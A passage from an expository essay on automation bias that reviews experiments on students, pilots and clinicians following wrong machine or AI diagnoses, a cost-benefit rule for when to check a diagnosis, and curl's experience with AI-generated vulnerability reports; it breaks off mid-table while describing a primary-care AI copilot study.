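Seeing an aid fail has a narrower effect than one might hope. Bahner and colleagues gave half their students a training session in which the aid raised no alarm for two of ten faults. The other half received only the warning that failures could happen. In the main session, the students who had experienced the misses opened more readings during quiet periods (19 a minute against 14). When the aid first missed a fault in that session, 18% of them failed to notice, against 80% of the students who had only been warned. At the second miss,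 the figures were 18% and 22%, as the warned students had by then experienced a miss themselves.

But the training did not affect how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked them equally little and followed the false one about equally often. The false diagnosis came immediately after the aid's second miss, so many of the students who accepted it had just found a fault that the aid had overlooked. They had apparently learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not that it could name the wrong one. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, false diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but not watch the system more closely between alarms.

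Judging each function of a machine separately is reasonable, because one may be much more reliable than another. Bahner and colleagues call it desirable. But it means that experience with a machine's omissions may not protect people against commission errors. A radiologist who has caught an AI system overlooking fractures may search carefully for others it missed and still accept the fractures it reports.

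These results complicate the conclusion of the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Warnings did not prevent it in AutoCAMS, but experiencing a single failure made the matching error much rarer. Two students still made it. All this happened within a few hours, however, and Manzey and colleagues point out that habits with real systems develop over months and years. These experiments don't show whether a doctor who sees one false diagnosis will still be checking months later.

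### Pilots and false engine warnings

The AutoCAMS participants were students with a few hours of training, so their results may not hold for professionals. Kathleen Mosier, one of the psychologists who introduced the idea of automation bias, tested airline pilots in flight simulators in a 1992 study with Palmer and Degani. Crews had to deal with engine trouble while the instruments gave conflicting signs about which engine was in the worse state. Of the crews using an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft itself, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

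The 25% rate of wrong shutdowns with the paper checklist shows that the situation was confusing even without automation, so blaming the electronic checklist for every wrong shutdown would overstate its effect. But the rate with the electronic checklist was three times as high.

Mosier and colleagues published another simulator study in 1998, in which pilots flew alone. A message told them that an engine was on fire, although the other instruments showed no sign of it. Every pilot shut the engine down. This is weaker evidence of bias than the AutoCAMS results, because shutting an engine down on a doubtful warning may be sensible. An airliner can fly on its remaining engine, and ignoring a real fire could destroy the aircraft. Students who ordered the wrong repair in AutoCAMS had no comparable safety reason to do so.

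More troublingly, when asked about the event afterwards, 67% of the pilots recalled at least one further sign of fire that had not been there. Like the students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, they reported evidence that would have been present if the machine had been right. The pilots may have formed these false memories only after acting, so the memories need not have caused the shutdowns, but they make such errors hard to investigate by interview. A doctor who sincerely says that a scan looked consistent with a clot could be describing the AI-generated summary instead of the scan.

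In the icing study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots could feel evidence against a wrong diagnosis without having to look it up. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane make an aircraft handle differently, yet when the aid identified the wrong kind, many pilots followed it despite what they felt in the controls. When the aid was correct, pilots responded correctly considerably more often than they did without it, whether it gave only a diagnosis or a recommendation. The finding that the version with a recommendation did more harm when wrong is less secure, because a later attempt to replicate the difference between the two displays failed.

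Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. The 2010 review also found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices.

### Effort, trust, responsibility and workload

None of the common explanations for why people follow a wrong machine diagnosis accounts for all three routes. Laziness, too much trust, willingness to let the machine take responsibility, and overwork each account for some of the results.

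The effort of checking clearly helps explain why some people do not check a diagnosis. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checking steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Students with the most automated aid completed the smallest share of the hardest checks. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions, which took longer. All the students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was an efficient way to save effort. But saving effort cannot explain why 11 of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis did so after completing the full check.

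Another AutoCAMS experiment gives further reason to doubt the effort explanation. Thirty-two students each worked one session during the day and one between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The researchers thought that tired people might save effort by relying more on the aid. Instead, the students checked more at night, opening 97% of the necessary readings compared with 92% by day. The false diagnosis came in the second session, which was at night for half of them. Seven of the 16 students who met it by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. The students rated the night session as more effortful, and they were slower to click on the icon that tested their reaction time. They seem to have known that they were impaired and to have taken more care with the main task at the expense of the reaction-time task. The students had missed only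 one night of sleep and were working on a simulated spacecraft, so the result does not show that tired doctors would make better decisions, but it does suggest that fatigue does not automatically lead to over-reliance.

Trust explains why an early failure has any effect, and it is surely part of the reason people skip checks, but it predicts the details of their behavior poorly. The students' trust recovered after the early failure while their checking stayed the same, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had seen five. Manzey and colleagues also note that nearly all the students who had never seen a failure skipped some checks, but only a minority followed the false diagnosis. Individual differences must therefore play a part, though the experiments do not identify which ones.

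People may feel less responsible when they work with a machine, treating it as a colleague and leaving part of the job to it, as members of a group sometimes do with each other. The AutoCAMS experiments cannot test this, because the experimenters never varied who was responsible. The 1998 study of pilots did test it, and telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this correlation does not prove that feeling accountable makes people check more. Sharing the work with another person might not help, since the 2010 review found automation bias in teams too.

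Workload is the explanation with the most support in the wider literature. According to the 2010 review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. AutoCAMS always included such tasks, so its results cannot show what would happen without them. They do count against the simplest version, that people over-rely on machines because they feel overloaded. Students with an aid reported less workload than those without one. Those with the most automated aid reported the largest drop, but they followed the false diagnosis about as often as the others with an aid.

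A better explanation concerns where people direct their attention rather than how much work there is. When an aid has been right many times, its diagnosis seems to need the least attention, so people focus on other parts of the job. Some stop opening the readings, while others still open them out of habit from their training but don't think about what they show. Manzey and colleagues favour this explanation, which accounts for 10 of the 11 errors in their second experiment. It does not explain discounting, in which a person pays attention but still reaches the wrong conclusion.

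### Whether more automation makes the errors worse

If people become less attentive as the machine does more, wrong diagnoses should be more dangerous at higher degrees of automation. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the first by Manzey and colleagues, appears to confirm this. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by the results achieved with them. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order).

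Performance improved with more automation while the automation worked (average tau +0.51 across 16 experiments) and worsened with more automation when it failed (−0.34 across nine). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also select an action, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90. On this evidence, a machine that names the disease would be much safer than one that also recommends the treatment.

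These figures, however, cover a different kind of failure, in which the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the job by hand. People then know that the machine is no longer helping, whereas with a wrong diagnosis everything appears to be working. The meta-analysis counted errors such as following wrong advice separately, as loss of situation awareness, meaning that people no longer know what state the system is in. For this category, the average tau was −0.29 across 11 experiments. Five found that more automation made things worse, four found no relation and two found the opposite.

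The −0.90 also rests on limited evidence. It is the average of only two results, because the other four experiments didn't measure how people coped after a complete breakdown. Both results came from AutoCAMS, one from the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues and the other from the experiment with sleep-deprived students. In neither experiment did the degree of automation make a significant difference to how many people followed the false diagnosis. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43% of students followed it when the aid gave only a diagnosis, 50% when it added a list of actions, and 36% when it also carried out the repair. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the percentages show no steady rise.

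Other experiments do suggest a rise. In one on military command decisions, cited by Manzey and colleagues, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a specific best option. Together with the original icing study, this experiment makes it plausible that recommendations add some risk in some settings. A diagnosis alone still can't be treated as safe, since 43% of the students who received one followed it when it was wrong.

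Whether people save time by agreeing quickly may matter as much as how much of the task the system automates. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, students with the most automated aid ordered repairs after about 21 seconds on average, against 28 for the others, although the diagnosis on the screen was the same. They could finish the whole job sooner by confirming it quickly. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, the most automated aid carried out its plan after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. People with that aid spent more time checking the diagnosis than people with a less automated one. A doctor who can clear an AI-generated summary from a queue with one click, like the AutoCAMS students, saves time by agreeing.

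## When checking a diagnosis is worth its cost

It is sometimes sensible for a doctor to save time by quickly accepting an AI-generated diagnosis. A doctor who checks everything a nearly faultless system produces has less time for cases where checking would catch more errors. Accepting a wrong diagnosis therefore does not by itself show that the doctor was careless.

### Moray and Inagaki's objection

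In 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to studies that inferred complacency from missed faults. An operator with many instruments cannot watch them all at once, so the best policy is to check each one as often as its failure rate and importance justify, which for a very reliable machine means seldom. Someone who follows that policy perfectly will still sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails. They argued that researchers must therefore show that operators checked less often than the best policy required before calling them complacent. They also wrote, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

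In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that complacency has to mean checking less than some standard, but replied that researchers can measure checking directly instead of inferring it from errors. Eye trackers and the AutoCAMS log both provide such measurements.

Judging people by the AutoCAMS checking score treats every diagnosis as worth checking. This was fair to students who were told to check every one, but a doctor with a full waiting room has to choose which to check. That choice depends on how much time and effort a check takes and what it is likely to prevent.

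### A rule for when to check

Let p be the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis, and c the money, time or other resources a check uses. L and c must be in the same unit.

Acting without a check has an expected loss of p × L. Checking costs c every time, and some errors still get through, with an expected loss of p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is therefore better when:

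c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

This simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent. With illustrative values of d = 0.9, L = 1,000 and c = 20, the answer depends on p:

| | p = 0.06 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a check (p × L) | 60 | 10 |
| Expected loss that a check prevents (p × d × L) | 54 | 9 |
| Cost of the check (c) | 20 | 20 |
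| Better course | Check | Do not check |

The break-even point is an error rate of about 2.2%, or one wrong diagnosis in 45.

Suppose a doctor receives 10,000 diagnoses with p = 0.01 and checks none of them. She will act on about 100 wrong ones. Checking them all would have prevented 90 of those errors and saved 90,000, but it would have cost 200,000. An investigator who looks into any one of the 100 cases will find an injured patient and a scan that the doctor never opened. He would find the same thing if she were complacent, so to tell whether she was, he has to ask what she could have known about p, d, L and c before anything went wrong.

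The rule simplifies real life by assuming that an error the doctor catches causes no further loss. It also requires someone to measure a fatal haemorrhage and ten minutes of a doctor's time on the same scale. Few people would want to do that precisely, but a rough comparison is often enough. If L is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even error rate falls to about one in 4,500, and hardly any diagnostic system is reliable enough to go unchecked.

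### When nobody knows the error rate

A doctor who doesn't know p can use an average. If she thinks the system's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, her p is 3.5%, and a check prevents an expected loss of 31.5. That is more than 20, so she should check.

Experience is a poor guide to p for anyone who rarely checks, because people never learn of many of their errors. Aerossurance recounts a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in May 2015, in which track workers walked back along a line where trains were still running. They had already done this once without incident and assumed it would be safe again. But even if such a walk had a 6% chance of going wrong, the first one would go well 94% of the time.

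Checking is more informative, but it takes many checks to justify stopping. With the values above, a doctor would need about 150 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below the break-even point. Those checks would cost 3,000. Each one also helps her decide what to do about later diagnoses, a benefit the rule leaves out. For the same reason, it can make sense to keep checking a random sample of diagnoses from a reliable system, whose error rate may change with a software update or a new group of patients.

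An average error rate can also hide the cases where checking pays. Suppose that a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 1% of them wrong overall, but that 100 of the scans are blurred. It gets 5.5% of the blurred scans wrong and 0.5% of the sharp ones. The three possible policies have these expected costs:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
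| Check everything | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Check only the blurred scans | 2,000 | 5,050 | 7,050 |

A doctor can follow the lowest-cost policy only if they know which scans are blurred. In the emergency-department example, the summary left out the blur and the probability of 0.71. If that probability was accurate, p was 0.29 and a check would have prevented an expected loss of 261, about 13 times the cost of the check. The doctor could have worked this out if the summary had included the probability. Designers can also reduce the cost of checks, for instance by making the system show the evidence for its diagnosis.

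### Why the check has to be independent

The value of d depends on the person checking as well as on the evidence. Suppose that an AI system gets 6% of diagnoses wrong and that a doctor working alone would get 15% wrong. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation ignores right diagnoses that the doctor wrongly overturns. If the doctor's errors are independent of the machine's, the share of diagnoses that stay wrong after the check is:

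0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009, or 0.9%

Now suppose that the doctor sees the machine's diagnosis first and simply follows it in 65% of the cases where it is wrong. In the other 35% he judges for himself, with his usual error rate of 15%. The share that stays wrong is then:

0.06 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.15) = 0.042, or about 4.2%

The machine gets 600 of 10,000 diagnoses wrong. The independent doctor lets 90 of these errors through and the deferential doctor about 420, although they are equally skilled.

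In the rule, d is 0.85 for the independent doctor and only about 0.30 for the deferential one. With L at 1,000 and c at 20, the independent check prevents an expected loss of 51, well above its cost. The deferential check prevents about 18, which is less than its cost. A hospital that adds a second signature to every AI diagnosis may therefore spend more on the check than the check saves. The remedy would be to make the second opinion more independent, since dropping the check would leave all 600 errors in place.

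A doctor's check may not be independent even if the doctor hasn't seen the AI system's answer. A blurred patch that the system misreads as a clot may also look like one to a radiologist, in which case the two will often be wrong about the same scans. The woman's haemoglobin result did not depend on the blurred image, so it could have raised a doubt that a second look at the scan might not have raised.

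### People with and without an aid

An experiment with 80 students shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of a mostly reliable aid. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students who had an automated monitoring aid with students who did the same tasks without one. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. At 100 points during the session, an event on the gauges or map required them to press a button. The aid announced these events and told students which response to make, but it missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

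| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Misses, the 6 events that the aid did not flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |

The aid made students more accurate overall, but much less accurate on the events where it failed. They followed 65% of its wrong directives, the same share as the deferential doctor did in the calculation above.

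Whether the aid was worth having depends on which errors do the most harm. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. If an error on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. In medicine, the cases a machine gets wrong may well be the unusual ones, and errors on those are not necessarily harmless.

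The results make it hard to argue, as Moray and Inagaki could, that students with a good aid were right to watch the gauges less. Students without the aid steered the same marker and still missed almost none of the six events, so it was possible to watch the gauges while steering. The students with the aid also did not use the attention they saved to steer better, since the groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the target.

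At the end of the session, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when its directives were right 94% of the time. By that estimate p was 0.18, and because the gauges were always right, d was close to 1. Glancing at a gauge would therefore have been worthwhile unless the effort outweighed 18% of the loss from a wrong response. But the students may have formed this estimate only late in the session, and nobody had told them how bad a wrong response would be, so some of them may have been reasonable not to check. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), though they may have thought so because they had caught more.

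### Who pays for the check

The rule compares the effort of a check with the loss it prevents, as though one person bore both. In a hospital, the doctor spends time on the check, but the patient suffers if a wrong diagnosis goes unnoticed. When someone passes on a second-hand diagnosis of a software fault, they can often leave all the checking to the recipient.

The project behind curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, for a time paid a reward, or bug bounty, to anyone who reported a genuine vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). People began to send in reports that an LLM had written and nobody had verified, and curl's maintainers have dealt with such reports for several years. In his 2025 blog post *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that this "AI slop" made up about 20% of that year's submissions. Only about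 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. If those times were typical, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

The senders faced a very different tradeoff. Curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, more than $1,100 each on average, so even a one-in-a-hundred chance of a reward could justify a few minutes with a chatbot. Checking the report would have taken the sender time and skill, while sending it unchecked took almost no effort.

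According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg tried to change this by requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned offenders, but they could return the next day with new accounts. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough. The project ended the bounty at the start of February 2026.

The reports then became much better, and the work increased. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, gives a rate of about one report a day for that period, up from one every 50 hours in 2025, with 15–16% confirmed as vulnerabilities and another 30% as ordinary bugs. Stenberg said in his October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report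 took hours to days to process and that better ones took longer. This is probably because a maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that does not exist, but has to study a real flaw to learn whether an attacker could use it.

Ignoring the reports would save the team time but put curl's users at risk. Curl has many billions of installations, so L is very large. Stenberg argues that the project cannot leave a real vulnerability open just because an AI found it.

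A batch of reports in November 2026 shows how much of a diagnosis can be right while its conclusion is wrong. Curl had asked to join OSS-Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans free software for security problems, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
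| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner was right 41 times out of 45 that something in the code needed fixing, but only five times that the flaw was a vulnerability, so p for the vulnerability claim was 0.89. Curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, so a few of the bugs might have counted under the old one. A maintainer who followed the one completely wrong report without checking it would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability the report described.

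Checking findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. Contrast sells software-security products and has an interest in such comparisons, but even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

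In his weekly report of 24 October 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had been receiving about ten new reports a day and would from then on handle those of low and medium severity in public. Anyone can now help assess them, not only the few members of the security team. He also wants reporters to do more of the work. A good report, he writes in *ignore the slop*, opens with a short explanation by the person sending it, who has to understand the finding to write that explanation.

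## How often clinicians follow wrong AI diagnoses

In experiments, doctors and nurses have accepted roughly half of the wrong AI diagnoses they saw. The share varies widely with the task and the participants, and it includes mistakes they would have made without AI. Few of the experiments measured how many errors the AI added, which anyone deciding whether to use a diagnostic system needs to know.

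### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences, of whether doctors with AI training would catch an LLM's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions.

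For each vignette, the physicians could consult conventional medical references and a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT. One group of 22 received the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

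Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the diagnoses a participant had considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. A second score covered only the first-choice diagnosis.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
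| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three clean cases, it must have scored about 62% for reasoning on the flawed ones, about 23 points below the first group. About 30% of the physicians did not consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

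Neither score measures how many physicians followed a planted error. According to a copy of the trial's registration on MedPath, a first-choice diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the most accurate, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and 0 if it was wrong. By the same reasoning as before, the first-choice score on the flawed cases was also about 62%. So at most about 38% of those answers were wrong, and fewer if some physicians earned half marks.

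The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Qazi and colleagues conclude that erroneous recommendations degrade physicians' performance, but they showed only that physicians do worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice. If physicians without AI would have scored 70% on the three flawed cases, 15 of the 23 points would be help that the second group missed, and only eight would be harm. If they would have scored 85%, all 23 points would be harm. A hospital deciding whether to use this system would want to know how much of the difference was harm.

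The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but the results cover 44. With 22 physicians in each group, losing a few could have changed the averages, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

### Doctors who had already given an answer

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) recorded each participant's diagnosis before they saw any advice. In the study, 259 primary-care physicians and medical students in Sweden viewed 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. They had to decide whether each eardrum was normal, showed an acute middle-ear infection, or had fluid behind it without an acute infection. The distinction matters because doctors often prescribe antibiotics for the acute infection.

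The participants then reviewed the same photographs in a new order, this time with diagnostic probabilities that seemed to come from an AI system but that one of the researchers had made up. The highest probability was for the right diagnosis in 18 photographs and for a wrong one in three.

Correct suggestions raised accuracy from 67% to 83%, and wrong ones lowered it from 41% to 25%. Because most suggestions were correct, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The average participant gained about three correct diagnoses on the 18 photographs with correct suggestions and lost about half of one on the three with wrong suggestions. These counts can't show whether the gain was worth the loss, because a missed infection and an unnecessary course of antibiotics do different amounts of harm, but it is hard to call the invented AI system's advice bad.

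Before seeing a wrong suggestion, participants had diagnosed the photograph correctly 322 times. They abandoned the correct diagnosis in 174 of those cases (54%) and kept it in 148. Schemmer and colleagues call the share kept relative self-reliance, which here was 148 / 322 = 0.46. Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after a right suggestion, was 784 / 1,530 = 0.51. This second ratio is less certain because the published counts imply an accuracy of 78% with right suggestions, not the 83% reported elsewhere in the paper. The counts for wrong suggestions match the reported accuracy.

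Some of the 174 changes were not caused by the AI system, because people who judge a hard picture twice sometimes give different answers. By the published counts, participants switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one about 9% of the time even when the suggestion agreed with them. Such changes were probably more common on the three photographs with wrong suggestions, which happened to be unusually difficult. Before seeing any AI suggestions, participants rated their confidence in those diagnoses at 3.2 out of 6, compared with 4.0 for the rest.

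That difficulty also makes some of the deference reasonable. A doctor who is nearly guessing has less reason to stick to her answer than one who can see an obvious infection. The same doctor may well accept 54% of wrong suggestions about unclear photographs and far fewer about clear ones.

### The effect of experience

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists the most. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

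| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the system's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, some radiologists were more than twice as likely as others to get the rating right. A department that reviewed its radiologists' work while the system was performing well would have seen little sign of this difference. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

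These figures, like those from Qazi's trial, compare performance with right advice to performance with wrong advice. They do not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without AI advice, so we cannot conclude that the inexperienced ones followed 80% of the wrong suggestions.

Unaided accuracy is known for the eardrum photographs. The last column below is calculated from ratios that Hedman and colleagues report for each group.

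| Clinical experience | Correct without AI, on the three photographs | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Correct first answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | About 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | About 55% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | About 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | About 47% |

Experienced doctors kept more of their correct diagnoses when given wrong advice, but the differences are modest. The most experienced group's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, the largest drop in the table. It was still more accurate than the other groups with wrong advice, mainly because it had been more accurate to begin with. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that wrong suggestions did not mislead this group, apparently because it kept slightly more correct answers than it gave up.

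The doctors also seem to have made more use of right suggestions. By the same kind of calculation, they corrected about 60% of their wrong first answers when the suggestion was right, compared with 48% for the students. In this case, experience made doctors somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, not just more sceptical.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis based on the number of criteria met. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They made the right decision 62.5% of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

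The second figure comes from only ten decisions, four of them right. On numbers that small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The results by training rest on even fewer:

| | Right decisions when the tool was right | Right decisions when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medical training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The trained clinicians did no better when the tool was right than when it was wrong, perhaps because they mostly ignored it. The trainees seem to have followed it more, but its correct suggestions only raised their accuracy from 65%, without the tool, to 69%. Across all participants, accuracy was lower with the tool (57%) than without it (67%), though the difference could be due to chance. Participants were slightly more confident when the tool was wrong than when it was right.

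The researchers had meant to remove every statement of the diagnosis from the case records, but they mistakenly left in a sentence saying that a child they called River had autism. The tool suggested that River did not. Two of the six participants who saw that suggestion made the right decision, compared with three of the six who worked without the tool, so the tool may have misled one person or nobody. Even without the tool, half of the participants missed or discounted the sentence that stated the diagnosis.

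Less experienced doctors may have the most to gain from AI and the most to lose. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of how AI helps doctors find collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese experiment in which the most junior readers improved most. In the study itself, AI also raised emergency specialists' results on subtle cases by 42.6 percentage points. A hospital that kept AI from its junior doctors to protect them from wrong advice would give up some of the largest benefits, and its specialists might still follow wrong advice.

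### Half of the wrong recommendations accepted

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation for each of 21 short fictional cases. Ten of the recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of 680 right ones (84%).

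Random guessing would also have led participants to accept 50% of the wrong recommendations, but they were not guessing, because they accepted more than half of the right ones. Overall, they made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who rejected every recommendation.

Participants also rated each recommendation for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it, before they learned whether it was right. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. The group therefore had some sense of which advice was wrong, yet accepted half of it. This does not prove that individuals accepted recommendations they doubted, since those who gave low ratings may have been the ones who rejected the advice.

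After every case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost ten points. Seeing the system fail did not seem to make them much less likely to accept wrong recommendations. They accepted the first one 28 times out of 68 (41%), less often than the average for all 11 wrong recommendations. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, students who had seen a single false diagnosis rarely followed a later one.

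The contrast may have arisen because the AutoCAMS students could open readings that showed whether a diagnosis was right. The nurses had only a short description of the patient and their own knowledge, so a nurse who doubted a recommendation might have had no way to check it. The researchers also did not randomise the order of right and wrong recommendations independently of the cases, so the later cases may have been harder to judge.

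Time pressure does not appear to explain the result either. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and the rest had no fixed limit, and each group accepted about 50% of the wrong recommendations. But the two groups saw different cases, which could have hidden an effect of the time limit.

The experiment is weak evidence about doctors. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify anyone's licence. Nurses routinely use diagnostic information, but many would not make the final decision on the kinds of diagnosis in the vignettes. An early user who learned that 11 of a diagnostic system's last 21 recommendations were wrong might also be less willing to accept its advice if a patient's health, rather than ten points, depended on the answer.

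### Specialists who relied little on AI

According to Choudhury and colleagues' summary of a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists who classified images with AI advice relied on the advice little overall, though more when it was right than when it was wrong.

That is better than accepting half of all wrong advice, but the wrong advice may still have done harm, because people can ignore most of a system's advice and still follow it when they are unsure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals that is probably the same one. Right advice increased the participants' chances of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold), while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

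Specialists sometimes follow wrong advice too. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Choudhury and colleagues also describe, inaccurate advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Some participants followed it repeatedly, including a substantial number of radiologists as well as physicians with less expertise in reading images. A profession's average can therefore hide the difference between people who nearly always check the advice and people who hardly ever do, much as it did among the AutoCAMS students.

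Relying too little on AI can also lead to errors. Medical Economics, a magazine for physicians, reports that distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts and can persist after they learn that the algorithm is more accurate than they are. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. Physicians who only corrected the AI's errors would have done better than it did, so the errors they corrected in those studies must have been offset by correct answers they overruled.

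### Mistakes the doctors would have made anyway

Some doctors who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often this happens, using errors the AI system made on its own.

Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by an LLM. The doctors could ask questions and request examinations that are possible in a primary-care clinic, but they could not order scans or laboratory tests. An AI assistant followed every conversation and produced a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to either show the doctor this output or hide it. Because the assistant ran in both cases,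 the researchers knew what it would have suggested even when the doctor could not see it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
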